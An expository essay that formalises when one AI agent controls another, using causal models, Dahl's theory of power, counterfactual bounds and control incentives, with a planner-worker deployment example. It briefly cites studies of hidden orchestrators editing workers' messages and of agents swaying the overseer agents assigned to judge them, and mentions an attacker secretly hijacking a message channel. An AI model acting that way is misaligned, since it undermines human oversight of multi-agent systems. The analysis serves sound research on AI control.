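# Causal and counterfactual definitions of one AI agent controlling another

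## What it means to ask whether one AI agent controls another

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses actions to carry out a task. Many systems run several agents at once, some of which direct others. Under one causal definition, agent A controls agent B to the extent that changing what A does, while leaving the rest of the set-up alone, changes what B does.

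A planner agent decides whether a new software version should go live and sends a worker agent one of two messages, "deploy" or "hold". The worker deploys with probability 0.9 after "deploy" and with probability 0.2 after "hold". It usually follows the planner's message, but on average it fails to release one in ten of the versions the planner approves and releases one in five of those the planner wants to hold. Does the planner control the worker, and if so, how much?

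The question matters in practice because people have begun to write rules that limit hierarchy among agents. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money on a person's behalf, arranges the agents in a tree with the human at the root and sets a configurable maximum depth of five. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for deciding what agents may do, allows for delegation chains that extend only up to a fixed length K. Claude Code, a coding tool, is stricter. The session that leads a team of agents stays its leader permanently, and the other members cannot start teams of their own, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. All these rules are based on links in a formal chart of which agent created or delegated to which, so a rule about which agent actually steers another needs a different test.

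An organisation chart can omit an agent that controls others. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, told worker agents only that they were equal members of a team, while a hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages that reached them as automatic policy updates. Agents can also influence those above them on the chart. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that agents asking for approval could sway the overseer agents assigned to judge them, and *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes coordinating agents that often act on one subagent's risky advice even when another subagent contradicts it. Control can also arise where there is no chart. In one of the incidents that Simon (2026) examines in *The Crowd in the Machine*, some agents in a population of peers came to direct others although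 nobody had assigned any roles. Formal approval, too, may involve no judgement. When a Claude Code teammate submits a plan, the software immediately grants approval in the lead's session without the lead reviewing the plan.

### The example as a causal model

An exact definition of "changing what A does" starts with a list of variables. Three are enough here: T, the result of an automated test of the new version (pass or fail); M, the planner's message; and W, what the worker does. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another where the first directly affects the second. If the planner reads the test result and the worker reads only the message, the graph is T → M → W.

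A structural causal model adds the quantities that arrows leave out. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition of the model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For each variable, the model has a function that sets the variable's value from its direct causes. It also has a probability distribution over background factors, which the model leaves unexplained and which are the only source of randomness. The worker's probabilities of deploying, 0.9 and 0.2, must therefore come from a background factor. The simplest choice is a number E, drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each new version, which stands for whatever makes the worker more or less ready to deploy that time. The worker deploys after "deploy" if E is below 0.9, and after "hold" only if E is below 0.2. The example also assumes that 60% of versions pass the test and that the planner sends "deploy"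 exactly when a version passes.

Unlike T, M and W are variables that an agent chooses, which Everitt and colleagues call decision nodes. A decision node has no function until the agent selects one. That function is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action based on what it observes. Their analysis covers a single decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to several agents, each with its own decisions and payoffs. Once every agent has a policy, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and one can compute with it.

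Whether the planner controls the worker depends a good deal on their policies, because the numbers 0.9 and 0.2 belong to the worker's policy, not the planner's. The same planner would have no control over a worker that ignores messages.

### The basic definition

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The intervention do(M = hold) deletes the planner's policy and puts the constant "hold" in its place. The arrow from T to M disappears, and every other function stays as it was. Control in the causal sense is then the difference between two such settings, which the literature on causality calls a total effect:

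P(W = deploy | do(M = deploy)) − P(W = deploy | do(M = hold)) = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

In other words, forcing the message one way rather than the other changes the worker's action, on average, for seventy versions in every hundred.

The total effect would be 1 for a worker that always obeyed the planner, 0 for one that ignored it, and −1 for one that always did the opposite of what the planner asked. In this sense, the planner would control the last worker as fully as the first. The definition doesn't set how large an effect must be to count as control, so anyone using it in a rule about hierarchy would have to choose a threshold.

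The total effect is also an average, so opposite effects can cancel. If a worker obeys the planner on half of all versions and does the opposite on the other half, it deploys half the time under either message. The total effect is then zero, even though the planner's message determines whether each version is deployed. Everitt and colleagues use a more sensitive criterion, on which a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision under some setting of the background factors. This worker meets that criterion, but so would one that responded to the planner on only one version in a million, so a measure of the effect's size is still useful.

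One can also intervene on the planner's whole rule rather than on one message. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in an essay on what agency means in causal terms, give the policy behind a decision its own node, so the graph can represent this kind of change. Under the planner's present rule, the worker deploys 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of versions. Replacing the rule with "always hold" lowers the share by 42 percentage points, to 20%, and replacing it with "always deploy" raises it by 28 points, to 90%. Both changes are smaller than the 70-point gap between 20% and 90% because the planner was already sending "hold" for failing versions and "deploy" for passing ones, so each replacement alters only some of the messages. The size of the effect depends on which rule replaces the planner's and on whether the worker learns of the change in time to revise its own policy.

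### Agreement without influence

Hammond and colleagues follow Pearl in sorting causal questions by how much one must know to answer them. Questions of association are about prediction from what one observes, such as how many versions the worker deployed among those for which the planner sent "deploy", and data are enough to answer them. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody set the message, and answering them requires a graph whose arrows reflect real causes. Counterfactual questions are about what the worker would have done in a particular past case if the message had been different, and answering them requires the functions themselves.

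In the running example, association and intervention give the same answer because the worker reads only the message. They give different answers if the worker instead reads the test result and ignores the planner, so that the graph is M ← T → W. When a version passes, the planner sends "deploy" and the worker deploys. When a version fails, the planner sends "hold" and the worker does nothing. The worker therefore always deploys after "deploy" and never after "hold", an association of 1 − 0 = 1, which is stronger than the 0.7 for the worker that responds to the message. But if we force the message to be "hold", the worker still deploys the 60% of versions that pass, and it deploys the same 60% if we force the message to be "deploy". The total effect of the message on the worker is zero. The worker has no effect on the planner either, since no arrow leads from W to M. Statisticians call this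 confounding, where a common cause makes two things vary together although neither affects the other.

The usual remedy is to compare cases in which the common cause is the same. Here that would mean checking whether, among versions that passed, the worker behaved differently when the planner sent "hold". No such cases exist, because the planner never sends "hold" after a pass. A system whose worker reads only the message and always obeys it would also produce exactly the same records of T, M and W. We therefore couldn't distinguish the two systems by collecting more logs, but we could by overriding the planner on a few versions.

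Something similar happens with real language models. The agents in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) are all instances of one model under different prompts, and the paper acknowledges that this alone may make one agent's output easy to predict from another's, even if no signal passed between them. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents that put forward more proposals hold more decision authority, and adding proposal activity to a statistical model raises the share of variance it explains from about 10% to about 69%. The paper leaves open whether this strong association reflects causal influence, accumulated reputation or the roles that agents had selected for themselves. Only causal influence would be control in the sense defined above.

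Counterfactuals are harder still. Suppose the planner sent "deploy" for a particular version and the listening worker deployed it. Would the worker have deployed it anyway after "hold"? The procedure from Hammond and colleagues starts with the evidence. The worker deployed after "deploy", so E must have been below 0.9. The next step is to change the message to "hold", keep this limit on E, and work out the result. The worker now deploys only if E is below 0.2, and a number below 0.9 is also below 0.2 with probability 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. So the chance that this deployment depended on the planner's message is about 0.78.

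That figure depends on a function that was chosen for convenience. Suppose instead that after "hold" the worker deploys when E is *above* 0.8. The probability of deploying after "hold" is still 0.2, and all observations and interventions on the message have the same probabilities as before. However, the worker now deploys under both messages only when E lies between 0.8 and 0.9, which has probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, given what happened. The chance that the deployment depended on the message therefore rises to about 0.89. Experiments on the message cannot distinguish the two models, because the worker gets only one message in each run and nobody sees what it would have done after the other. People who ask after an accident whether the planner was behind this particular deployment are asking about that counterfactual.

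### Control and authority

Authority is a recognised right to direct another agent, whether or not anyone uses or obeys it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats an agent's authority as the behaviours that its mandate and the record of delegations allow, and determines it independently of the agent's own policy. The 0.7 in the example, by contrast, comes entirely from a policy. A planner with full authority over its worker may therefore have no effect on it, and a worker without authority may influence its planner. In ordinary usage, "control" can also mean authority. For example, "span of control", a term that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows from human organisations, means the limits of one manager's hierarchical authority.

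### What each kind of evidence can supply

We can prove what follows from a definition. For instance, if no chain of arrows leads from M to W, the total effect of M on W is zero whatever the probabilities are. But such a theorem assumes the graph is correct, and we have to check whether a real worker reads the test result. A single constructed case, like the planner and worker that both follow the test, can refute a bad inference, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur in practice.

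In a simulation, the investigator writes the functions, so they can rerun an episode with the same random numbers and a different message, and observe the counterfactual directly. However, simulated agents tend to be much simpler than the ones companies deploy.

Experiments on language-model agents are less exact but more realistic. Smith and colleagues prompted one agent to influence another and compared the outcome with baseline runs without that prompt. In most settings, they ran each arm 100 times for every combination of models and scenario. The prompt is an intervention on the agent's policy because it changes the rule by which the agent chooses its messages. The comparison estimates the average effect of the prompt, but it cannot show whether any particular approval would have happened without it. Smith and colleagues also report the shift among only those runs in which the agent attempted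 the influence, and they warn that this second figure cannot be interpreted causally in the same way. The agent's own behaviour determines which runs are included, so the groups may differ in other ways.

Logs can come from systems in use, including those on which nobody would be allowed to experiment, but on their own they show only associations. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 707 runs in which teams of agents shared a forum. In 149 of them, the agents posted eight or more instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions over the whole run in only five of those 149, so a standing leader was rare by this measure. These counts don't show how many instructions changed what a teammate did, since some may have told an agent to do what it was about to do anyway.

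## Definitions that compare what an agent does with what it would have done

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can make B act in ways that B otherwise would not. He gives the example of two people giving orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right, which they all do. The other is a policeman who orders drivers to turn at an intersection where most cars go straight ahead, and they turn. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only his order changes what they do.

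Dahl puts a number on this with the case of a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%. If Dahl threatens to fail him, it rises to 99%. The amount of power, M, is the probability of the response when A performs the act minus its probability when A does not. The request therefore has an M of 0. The threat has an M of 0.98, which we can write as a total effect:

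P(reads | do(threat)) − P(reads | do(no threat)) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

Dahl himself used ordinary conditional probabilities and avoided equating power with causation because he thought that would raise unsolved philosophical problems. The translation works because he also assumes that nothing else relevant to Jones's reading has changed.

In his work of the 1950s, Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, took "A has power over B" to mean that A's behaviour causes B's. The historical essay *Herbert Simon's Causality* gives his test for the direction of causation: X determines Y if changing X alters Y but changing Y does not alter X. The planner's message determines the worker's action by this test, because changing the message changes what the worker does, whereas forcing the worker to deploy cannot change a message the planner has already sent. If the two agents exchange several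 messages, though, each affects the other. The asymmetry then holds between one message and the reply to it, so a claim that one agent controls the other has to specify which of their actions it is about.

These definitions do not identify which agent has authority. In another of Dahl's examples, a company's president announces new policies and the top officials comply immediately, but the head of sales had first proposed every one of those policies to him. The officials would have acted differently if the president had announced different policies, or if the head of sales had proposed different ones. Both affect the officials, but only the president has the authority to issue policy. Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably and acknowledges that the sociologist Max Weber treated authority as a special case. For Dahl, authority can be part of the *base* of A's power, meaning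 the resources that A can draw on. A's right to fail Jones is such a base, but it has no effect until A uses it, and M measures only the response.

The difference between conditional probabilities and interventions matters when somebody estimates M from records. Dahl considers ranking United States senators by how often the Senate passes the bills they vote for, minus how often it passes the bills they vote against. A senator who takes no position in advance, always guesses correctly how the majority will vote, and votes the same way gets the maximum score of 1, although it is the Senate that influences him. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. Forcing this senator to vote the other way would leave almost every result unchanged, so the total effect of his vote is close to zero. An AI agent that waited for its teammates to settle on a plan and then issued it as an instruction would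 look just as powerful in a log.

### The choice of baseline

"Otherwise" is unambiguous only if A has exactly two options. Instead of threatening Jones, A could ask him politely, offer him money or say nothing, and the chance that Jones reads the book may differ between these options. Dahl usually compares A's action with A doing nothing. For an AI agent, one could also compare its action with a default action, a randomly chosen action or the agent's absence.

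Suppose the worker in the running example deploys 50% of versions when it gets no message. If the engineers pick the message by tossing a coin, the worker deploys (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 55%. After the company's default message, "hold", it deploys 20%. If the company withdrew the planner, a human engineer would write the messages and send "deploy" for 80% of versions, so the worker would deploy 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%.

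| Baseline | Chance of deployment | Effect of "deploy" | Effect of "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Default message ("hold") | 0.20 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Random message | 0.55 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Planner absent | 0.76 | +0.14 | −0.56 |

A planner that sends "hold" has no effect compared with the default but a large effect compared with its own absence. The right baseline depends on what the comparison is for. Comparing a particular message with silence shows what that message added, while comparing the planner with its absence helps in deciding whether to keep it. A random message is a useful baseline when no action clearly counts as doing nothing. Unlike the other baselines, the default requires somebody to decide what the planner is normally supposed to do, so an effect measured against it depends on a judgement about the planner's role.

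The effect of "deploy" minus the effect of "hold" is 0.7 in every row. Dahl found the same pattern for a senator who can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. If the bill's chances of passing in these cases are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the effect of support plus the effect of opposition is (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂, so the baseline p₃ cancels. This helped Dahl because roll-call votes are always for or against, so the records contained no cases of doing nothing. However, the combined figure doesn't show whether the planner mostly brings about deployments or mostly prevents them.

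Silencing the planner and taking it away are also different operations on the model. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lists four basic interventions: fixing a variable, fixing the rule that generates a variable, adding a variable and removing one. It proves that every causal intervention in its models is a combination of these. Silencing the planner fixes M at the value "no message", whereas taking the planner away removes M, so the worker's rule loses an input and the modeller has to specify how the worker acts without it.

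### Measuring the size of an effect

A difference in probability is enough if only one of the worker's actions matters. With more actions, it can miss a great deal. Suppose a worker deploys half of all versions after either message, but deletes the other half after one message and passes them to a human after the other. The effect on deployment is zero, although the message decides what happens to half the versions. The total variation distance detects this. It adds up the absolute differences in probability over all the possible actions and halves the sum:

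½ (|0.5 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5

The distance is 0 if both messages lead to the same probabilities, and 1 if no action can follow both messages. When there are only two actions, it equals the size of the ordinary difference, so it is 0.7 in the running example. It has no sign, so it can be the same for an obedient worker and one that does the opposite of what the planner asks.

Effects can also vary with the context. If the worker ignores the planner on the 95% of versions that make routine changes and always obeys it on the 5% that affect customers' payments, the average effect is 0.05 and the largest is 1. The average describes an ordinary week fairly well, but somebody worried about payments needs to know the largest. However, the more contexts investigators examine, the more likely it is that the largest estimate is a fluke.

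Averaging can also make opposite effects cancel, as with the worker that obeys on half of all versions and does the opposite on the rest. If something in the records separates the two halves, such as the version's programming language, investigators can calculate the effect in each half and average the absolute values, which gives 1 instead of 0. Otherwise, the total effect is still 0 and doesn't reveal the planner's influence.

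We can also look for the largest effect among all the acts available to the planner. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compares five formal definitions, two of which use such extremes. The social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright defined A's power over B by the strongest act that A can perform. The sociologist Georg Karlsson defined it as the gap between the best and worst outcomes for B that A can bring about. If we apply a maximum to Dahl's example, Dahl has a power of 0.98 over Jones's reading even in a year when he only asks politely. Riker describes power as potential cause. A limit on how much one AI agent may control another could apply to what the agent does or to what it could do, and these may differ greatly.

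No single figure measures control over several workers and several kinds of action. Dahl could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought any ranking of the two by power would be arbitrary. The same problem arises in comparing a planner that shifts one worker's deployments by 0.7 with one that shifts the log format of a hundred workers by 0.2.

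Power over an outcome differs from power over an agent. Riker imagines three people who have equal chances of influencing a result and no chance of influencing one another. Under Dahl's definition, each has zero power over the others. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's index, which measures how often a voter would complete a winning majority, gives each person a third of the power. Three AI agents that vote on a deployment without seeing each other's votes are in this position, because they all affect whether the deployment goes ahead but none controls another.

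Riker's main criticism of definitions like Dahl's is that they treat a cause as a recipe, in which doing one thing makes another happen if everything else stays fixed. In an example he takes from Herbert Simon, bad weather reduces the wheat crop and the smaller crop raises the price, but only if demand for wheat stays the same. The 0.7 in the running example likewise holds only for a particular worker, prompt and mix of versions. Riker wanted a definition that explained the whole outcome, but a recipe is the right sort of answer for somebody deciding whether to change the planner, as long as they measure the effect again when conditions change.

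### Making a difference and steering

An agent can strongly affect what another agent does and still be unable to direct it. Suppose a faulty worker converts each message from a planner into a number by a complicated calculation and deploys if the number is even. Changing one word reverses the worker's action about half the time, but a planner that can't do the calculation has no way to make the worker deploy when it wants a deployment.

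A planner can steer a worker that does the opposite of what it is told, provided the planner knows the worker reacts this way. Dahl uses the term "negative power" for cases such as a son who would otherwise stay at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Riker points out that someone who knows about such a reaction can order the opposite of what they want.

To steer a worker fully, the planner also needs an effective message for each action it might want. Suppose the message has the same effect, 0.3, on two workers. The first deploys 30% of versions after "deploy" and none after "hold", so the planner can always prevent a deployment but can get one only 30% of the time. The second deploys every version after "deploy" and 70% after "hold", so the planner can always get a deployment but can prevent one only 30% of the time.

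One way to measure steering is to find the best message for each action that the planner might want, and then take the lowest of the resulting probabilities:

minimum over actions w of [maximum over messages m of P(W = w | do(M = m))]

In the running example, the planner can secure a deployment with probability 0.9 and prevent one with probability 0.8, so the measure is 0.8. It is 0.3 for both the cautious worker and the eager one. The measure isn't an effect and needs its own baseline, because a worker that ignored the planner and tossed a coin would score 0.5.

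### What would have happened in a particular case

The effects so far are averages over many versions. The counterfactual effect is the difference that another message would have made for a single version that the worker has already dealt with. In the running example, the probability that "hold" would have prevented a deployment that followed "deploy" was 0.78 under one assumption about the worker's function and 0.89 under another. These are the lowest and highest values consistent with the experiments.

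To see why, suppose the engineers choose the messages at random, so that the message is unrelated to the version and to the worker's state. Each occasion is then one of four types, according to what the worker would do after each message:

- with probability *a*, it would deploy after either message;
- with probability *c*, it would deploy after "deploy" but not after "hold";
- with probability *d*, it would deploy after "hold" but not after "deploy";
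- with probability *n*, it would not deploy after either.

The four probabilities add up to 1. The experiments also show that a + c = 0.9 and a + d = 0.2. Solving these three equations in terms of *a* gives c = 0.9 − a, d = 0.2 − a, and n = a − 0.1. None of these can be negative, so *a* must lie between 0.1 and 0.2.

If the planner sent "deploy" and the worker deployed, the worker would have deployed either after both messages or only after "deploy". "Hold" would have prevented the deployment only in the latter case, which has probability

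c / (a + c) = (0.9 − a) / 0.9

This is 0.7/0.9 (about 0.78) when *a* is 0.2, and 0.8/0.9 (about 0.89) when *a* is 0.1. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published general bounds of this kind in 2000. If the worker deploys with probability p after a random "deploy" and q after a random "hold", the lower bound is (p − q)/p, or 0 if that is negative, and the upper bound is (1 − q)/p, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

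More trials would give more exact values for the 0.9 and the 0.2, but they would not bring the bounds closer together. A worker for which *a* is 0.2, *c* is 0.7, *d* is 0 and *n* is 0.1 deploys 90% of versions after "deploy" and 20% after "hold". So does a worker for which *a* is 0.15, *c* is 0.75, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is 0.05, so no experiment on the messages can tell the two apart. Telling them apart would require observing a worker's responses to both messages on the same occasion, which is possible only if engineers can replay the run exactly, as in a simulation.

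Despite the gap between the bounds, both are above one half here, so an investigator can conclude that the deployment more likely than not depended on the message. If the worker deployed 50% of versions after "hold" instead of 20%, the bounds would be 0.44 and 0.56, and the investigator could not tell. The bounds also depend on which message was sent and how the worker responded. For a version that the worker held back after "hold", the probability that the worker would have deployed it after "deploy" is c/(c + n), which lies between 0.875 and 1 in the running example.

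Assumptions can narrow the range. If the engineers are sure that "hold" never causes a deployment that "deploy" would have avoided, then *d* is zero and the probability is 0.78. Tian and Pearl also showed how to combine experiments with records of what happened when nobody interfered. Suppose that a planner choosing its own messages sends "deploy" for half of all versions, and that the worker always does as it is told, because the planner can see what the worker is ready to do. When the engineers choose the messages at random, the worker still deploys 20% of versions after "hold". The planner would have chosen "deploy" for all of these, since the worker never deploys after a "hold" that the planner chose itself. So out of every 100 versions, the planner sends "deploy" for 50, of which 20 would have gone live anyway and 30 would not. The probability that a deployment depended on the planner's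 message is exactly 30/50, or 0.6. In the other 40% of deployments, the planner, like the chameleon, only predicted what the worker would do anyway.

### When the other agent knows about the intervention

The calculations above assume that the worker keeps the same policy whatever anyone does to the planner, but a worker that understands its situation might change its policy in response. Hammond and colleagues allow for this in structural causal games, their models of several agents. Each agent chooses its policy in light of the others' policies, and the usual assumption is that they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

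Suppose new versions pass the test with probability 0.4. The planner sees the result and truthfully reports "passed" or "failed". The worker sees only the report. It gains 1 by deploying a version that passed, loses 1 by deploying a version that failed, and gets nothing if it doesn't deploy. It should therefore deploy only if a pass is more likely than a failure. Because the reports are truthful, its best policy is to deploy only after "passed", so it deploys 40% of versions.

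Suppose somebody fixes the message. The result depends on whether they do so before or after the worker chooses its policy. In an unannounced, or *post-policy*, intervention, the worker has already chosen and doesn't know about the change. The worker then deploys every version if the message is always "passed" and none if it is always "failed", so the total effect of the message is 1 − 0 = 1.

In an announced or *pre-policy* intervention, the worker knows about the change when it chooses. The message now contains no information about the test, so the probability of a pass remains 0.4 whatever the message is. The worker never deploys, so the total effect is 0 − 0 = 0.

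The effect of 1 shows how heavily the worker relies on the planner's reports, and therefore what an attacker could achieve by secretly taking over the channel. The effect of 0 shows that the planner's influence came from the information in its reports. Once everyone knows the reports are empty, the worker will ignore them, whatever authority the planner has.

An intervention on either an action or a policy can be secret or announced. An action-level intervention fixes the planner's message for a single version, while a policy-level intervention replaces the planner's whole rule, for example by making it report "passed" every time. If the engineers make this replacement secretly, the share of versions that the worker deploys rises from 40% to 100%, an effect of +0.6. If they announce it, the share falls to 0%, an effect of −0.4.

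So far we have assumed that the planner is truthful. Suppose instead that it chooses its own policy and has the same payoffs as the worker. It is still a Nash equilibrium for the planner to report truthfully and the worker to follow its reports. In a second equilibrium, the planner reverses its reports, and the worker deploys only after "failed". In a third, the planner sends reports at random, and the worker ignores them and never deploys. The unannounced effect of "passed" compared with "failed" is 1 in the truthful equilibrium, −1 in the reversed one and 0 in the random one. All three have the same graph, payoffs and test results, so these facts don't determine how much control the planner has. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues ask causal questions about every equilibrium, such as whether an intervention would raise an agent's expected payoff in all of them.

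Mishra and colleagues extend the theory of these games to interventions that only some of the agents can see. Earlier work assumed that either all the agents know about an intervention or none do. If the planner's report goes to two identical workers and only one knows that somebody has fixed its value, the report has no effect on the informed worker and an effect of 1 on the other.

Mishra and colleagues' own example, taken from the economist Michael Spence, shows the same gap when the person with influence has no authority. A job applicant, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the applicant's education and decides whether to hire them. The applicant gains 5 by getting the job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting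 a hard worker.

If half of all applicants are hard-working, it is an equilibrium for everyone to go to university and for the firm to hire only graduates. An applicant secretly kept out of university would not be hired, so her education has an effect of 1 on the firm's decision. If the firm instead knows in advance that somebody will set every applicant's education, it cannot use education to tell who works hard. Hiring an applicant is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm on average, and rejecting one is worth −0.5. The firm therefore hires applicants with or without a degree, and the effect is 0. The applicant has no authority over the firm in either case.

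### Responding to an action and adapting to a policy

An agent can learn about an intervention without being told. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If somebody swaps these odds for a single round, the mouse still goes right, and its chance drops to 0.3. If the swap lasts for many rounds, the mouse can learn to go left, which brings its chance back to 0.7. A change that lasts long enough for the mouse to learn from it therefore works like an announced intervention, while a change in a single round works like an unannounced one.

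Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each ordinary variable a second node for the rule that generates it. In the planner and worker example, the arrow from M to W means the worker's action responds to the planner's message. An arrow from the planner's rule to the worker's rule means the worker would adopt a different rule if the planner did. Fixing a message changes neither rule, but changing the planner's rule can also change the worker's rule, and therefore its response to every later message.

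A worker may have either kind of arrow without the other. A simple script that deploys whenever it receives "passed" responds to every message but never adapts, so the effect of the message is 1 whether or not anybody announces that they have set the message. In the opposite case, suppose the worker decides whether to run a slow safety check, and the planner then decides whether to audit the version. Forcing an audit can't change whether the worker ran the check, because the worker has already acted. But if the planner adopts a policy of auditing every version and the worker knows this, the worker may start to run the check every time. Dahl requires A's act to come before B's response. The audit comes too late to meet this condition, but the policy meets it if the worker learns of the policy in time.

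Kenton and colleagues also define an agent by adaptation. A system is an agent if it would choose a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep operating a heater in the same way even if someone converted the heater into a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally would not change.

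The effect of an announced intervention on an AI worker therefore depends on what we count as the worker and how long we wait. A worker that ignores warnings about the planner will keep obeying false reports. Its engineers may notice after a few weeks and rewrite its instructions. If we count the engineers as part of the worker, setting the planner's reports could have an effect of 1 in the first week and 0 a month later.

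Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to separate influence that a system is trying to have from incidental influence. Imagine two planners that send identical messages with the same effect of 0.7 on the worker, so measuring the worker's response cannot distinguish them. One merely converts each test result into a message, while the other sends messages to get passing versions deployed. The engineers then change the worker so that it tends to do the opposite of what it is told, and they give both planners the chance to learn this. The first planner carries on as before, but the second starts sending "hold" for passing versions. This test concerns what a planner actually does, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether its goals would give an optimal planner a reason to influence the worker.

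## When an agent has an incentive to control another

The size of a planner's effect on a worker doesn't depend on what the planner gains from it, so to find out whether the planner has a reason to influence the worker, we have to add the planner's goals to the graph. This gives us a causal influence diagram, a causal graph without loops in which some nodes are decisions, some are utilities and the rest are ordinary variables. The agent makes the decisions that maximize the expected sum of its utilities. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding, and no arrows lead out of a utility. Influence diagrams began as a tool to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave if its training rewards it for a given objective.

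Suppose the planner in the running example gets a reward of 1 each time the worker deploys a version and 0 otherwise. The diagram is T → M → W → U, where the message M is the decision and U is this reward. Although the worker is also an agent, its action W is an ordinary variable because the theory covers only one decision. The worker therefore keeps its old policy and deploys with probability 0.9 after "deploy" and 0.2 after "hold".

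### From value of control to an incentive

A variable has positive *value of control* for an agent if the agent could earn more by setting that variable at will. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

max over π of 𝔼[U] < max over π and g of 𝔼[U_g]

where 𝔼 means the expected value, π is the agent's policy, and g is a new rule for X that the agent may also choose. The planner's best policy is to send "deploy" every time, which earns 0.9 on average. If it could also write the worker's rule, it would make the worker deploy every version and earn 1. Control of the worker's action is therefore worth another 0.1 to the planner.

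*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that this idea includes events the agent cannot bring about. A chess player would always gain if the opponent resigned immediately, so the resignation has positive value of control even if no move could cause it. Similarly, suppose the planner earns 1 when the worker deploys a passing version and loses 1 when the worker deploys a failing one. With 60% of versions passing, its best policy earns 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.46. If it could make every version pass, it would earn 0.9. The value of control of the test result is therefore 0.44, even though the planner sends its message after the result comes in and so cannot change it.

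Carey and colleagues therefore combine two steps. They first consider whether the agent would gain from a magical ability to set X, and then how the agent's real decision can change X. In 2020 they called the combination a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues renamed it the *instrumental control incentive* a year later, because controlling X is a means to earning utility. An agent has this incentive on X, given what it has observed, if for every optimal policy some alternative decision d makes

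𝔼[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ 𝔼[U | observations]

U_{X_d} is one counterfactual inside another. The inner one, X_d, is the value X would have had if the agent had decided d, with the same background factors. The outer one, U_{X_d}, is the utility the agent would get if X took that value while the agent's actual decision affected everything else as usual. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to control X.

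The planner that earns 1 per deployment has "deploy" as its optimal message, which earns it 0.9. It would earn 0.2 if the worker acted as it does after "hold". Because these differ, the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the worker's action.

The two copies matter only when the message affects the planner's earnings in more than one way. Suppose sending "deploy" also reduces the planner's earnings by 0.1. The planner then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by sending "deploy" and 0.2 by sending "hold", a difference of 0.6. To calculate U_{W_d} for "hold", we keep the 0.1 reduction from the "deploy" message the planner actually sent and change only the worker's response to what it would be after "hold", which gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The difference from 0.8 is 0.7, which is the part of the message's value that comes through the worker.

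Now suppose the planner earns 1 when its message matches the test result, whatever the worker does. Its best policy is to send "deploy" for passing versions and "hold" for failing ones, which always earns 1. The planner would still earn 1 if the worker acted as it does after the other message, so the planner no longer has an incentive to control the worker. The effect of the message on the worker is still 0.7 because the worker has not changed, so a planner can control a worker without having an incentive to do so.

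### What the graph alone can show

Everitt and colleagues prove that one can often rule out an incentive without knowing the probabilities. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through X to one of its utilities. When the planner earns money from deployments, the chain is M → W → U. When it earns money from accuracy, arrows lead to U from M and T but not from W, so no chain leads through W to U.

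This criterion is sound and complete. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains both terms for criteria of this kind. A criterion is sound if it rules out an incentive only when no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. Because this criterion is complete, every graph that has the chain fits at least one model in which the incentive exists.

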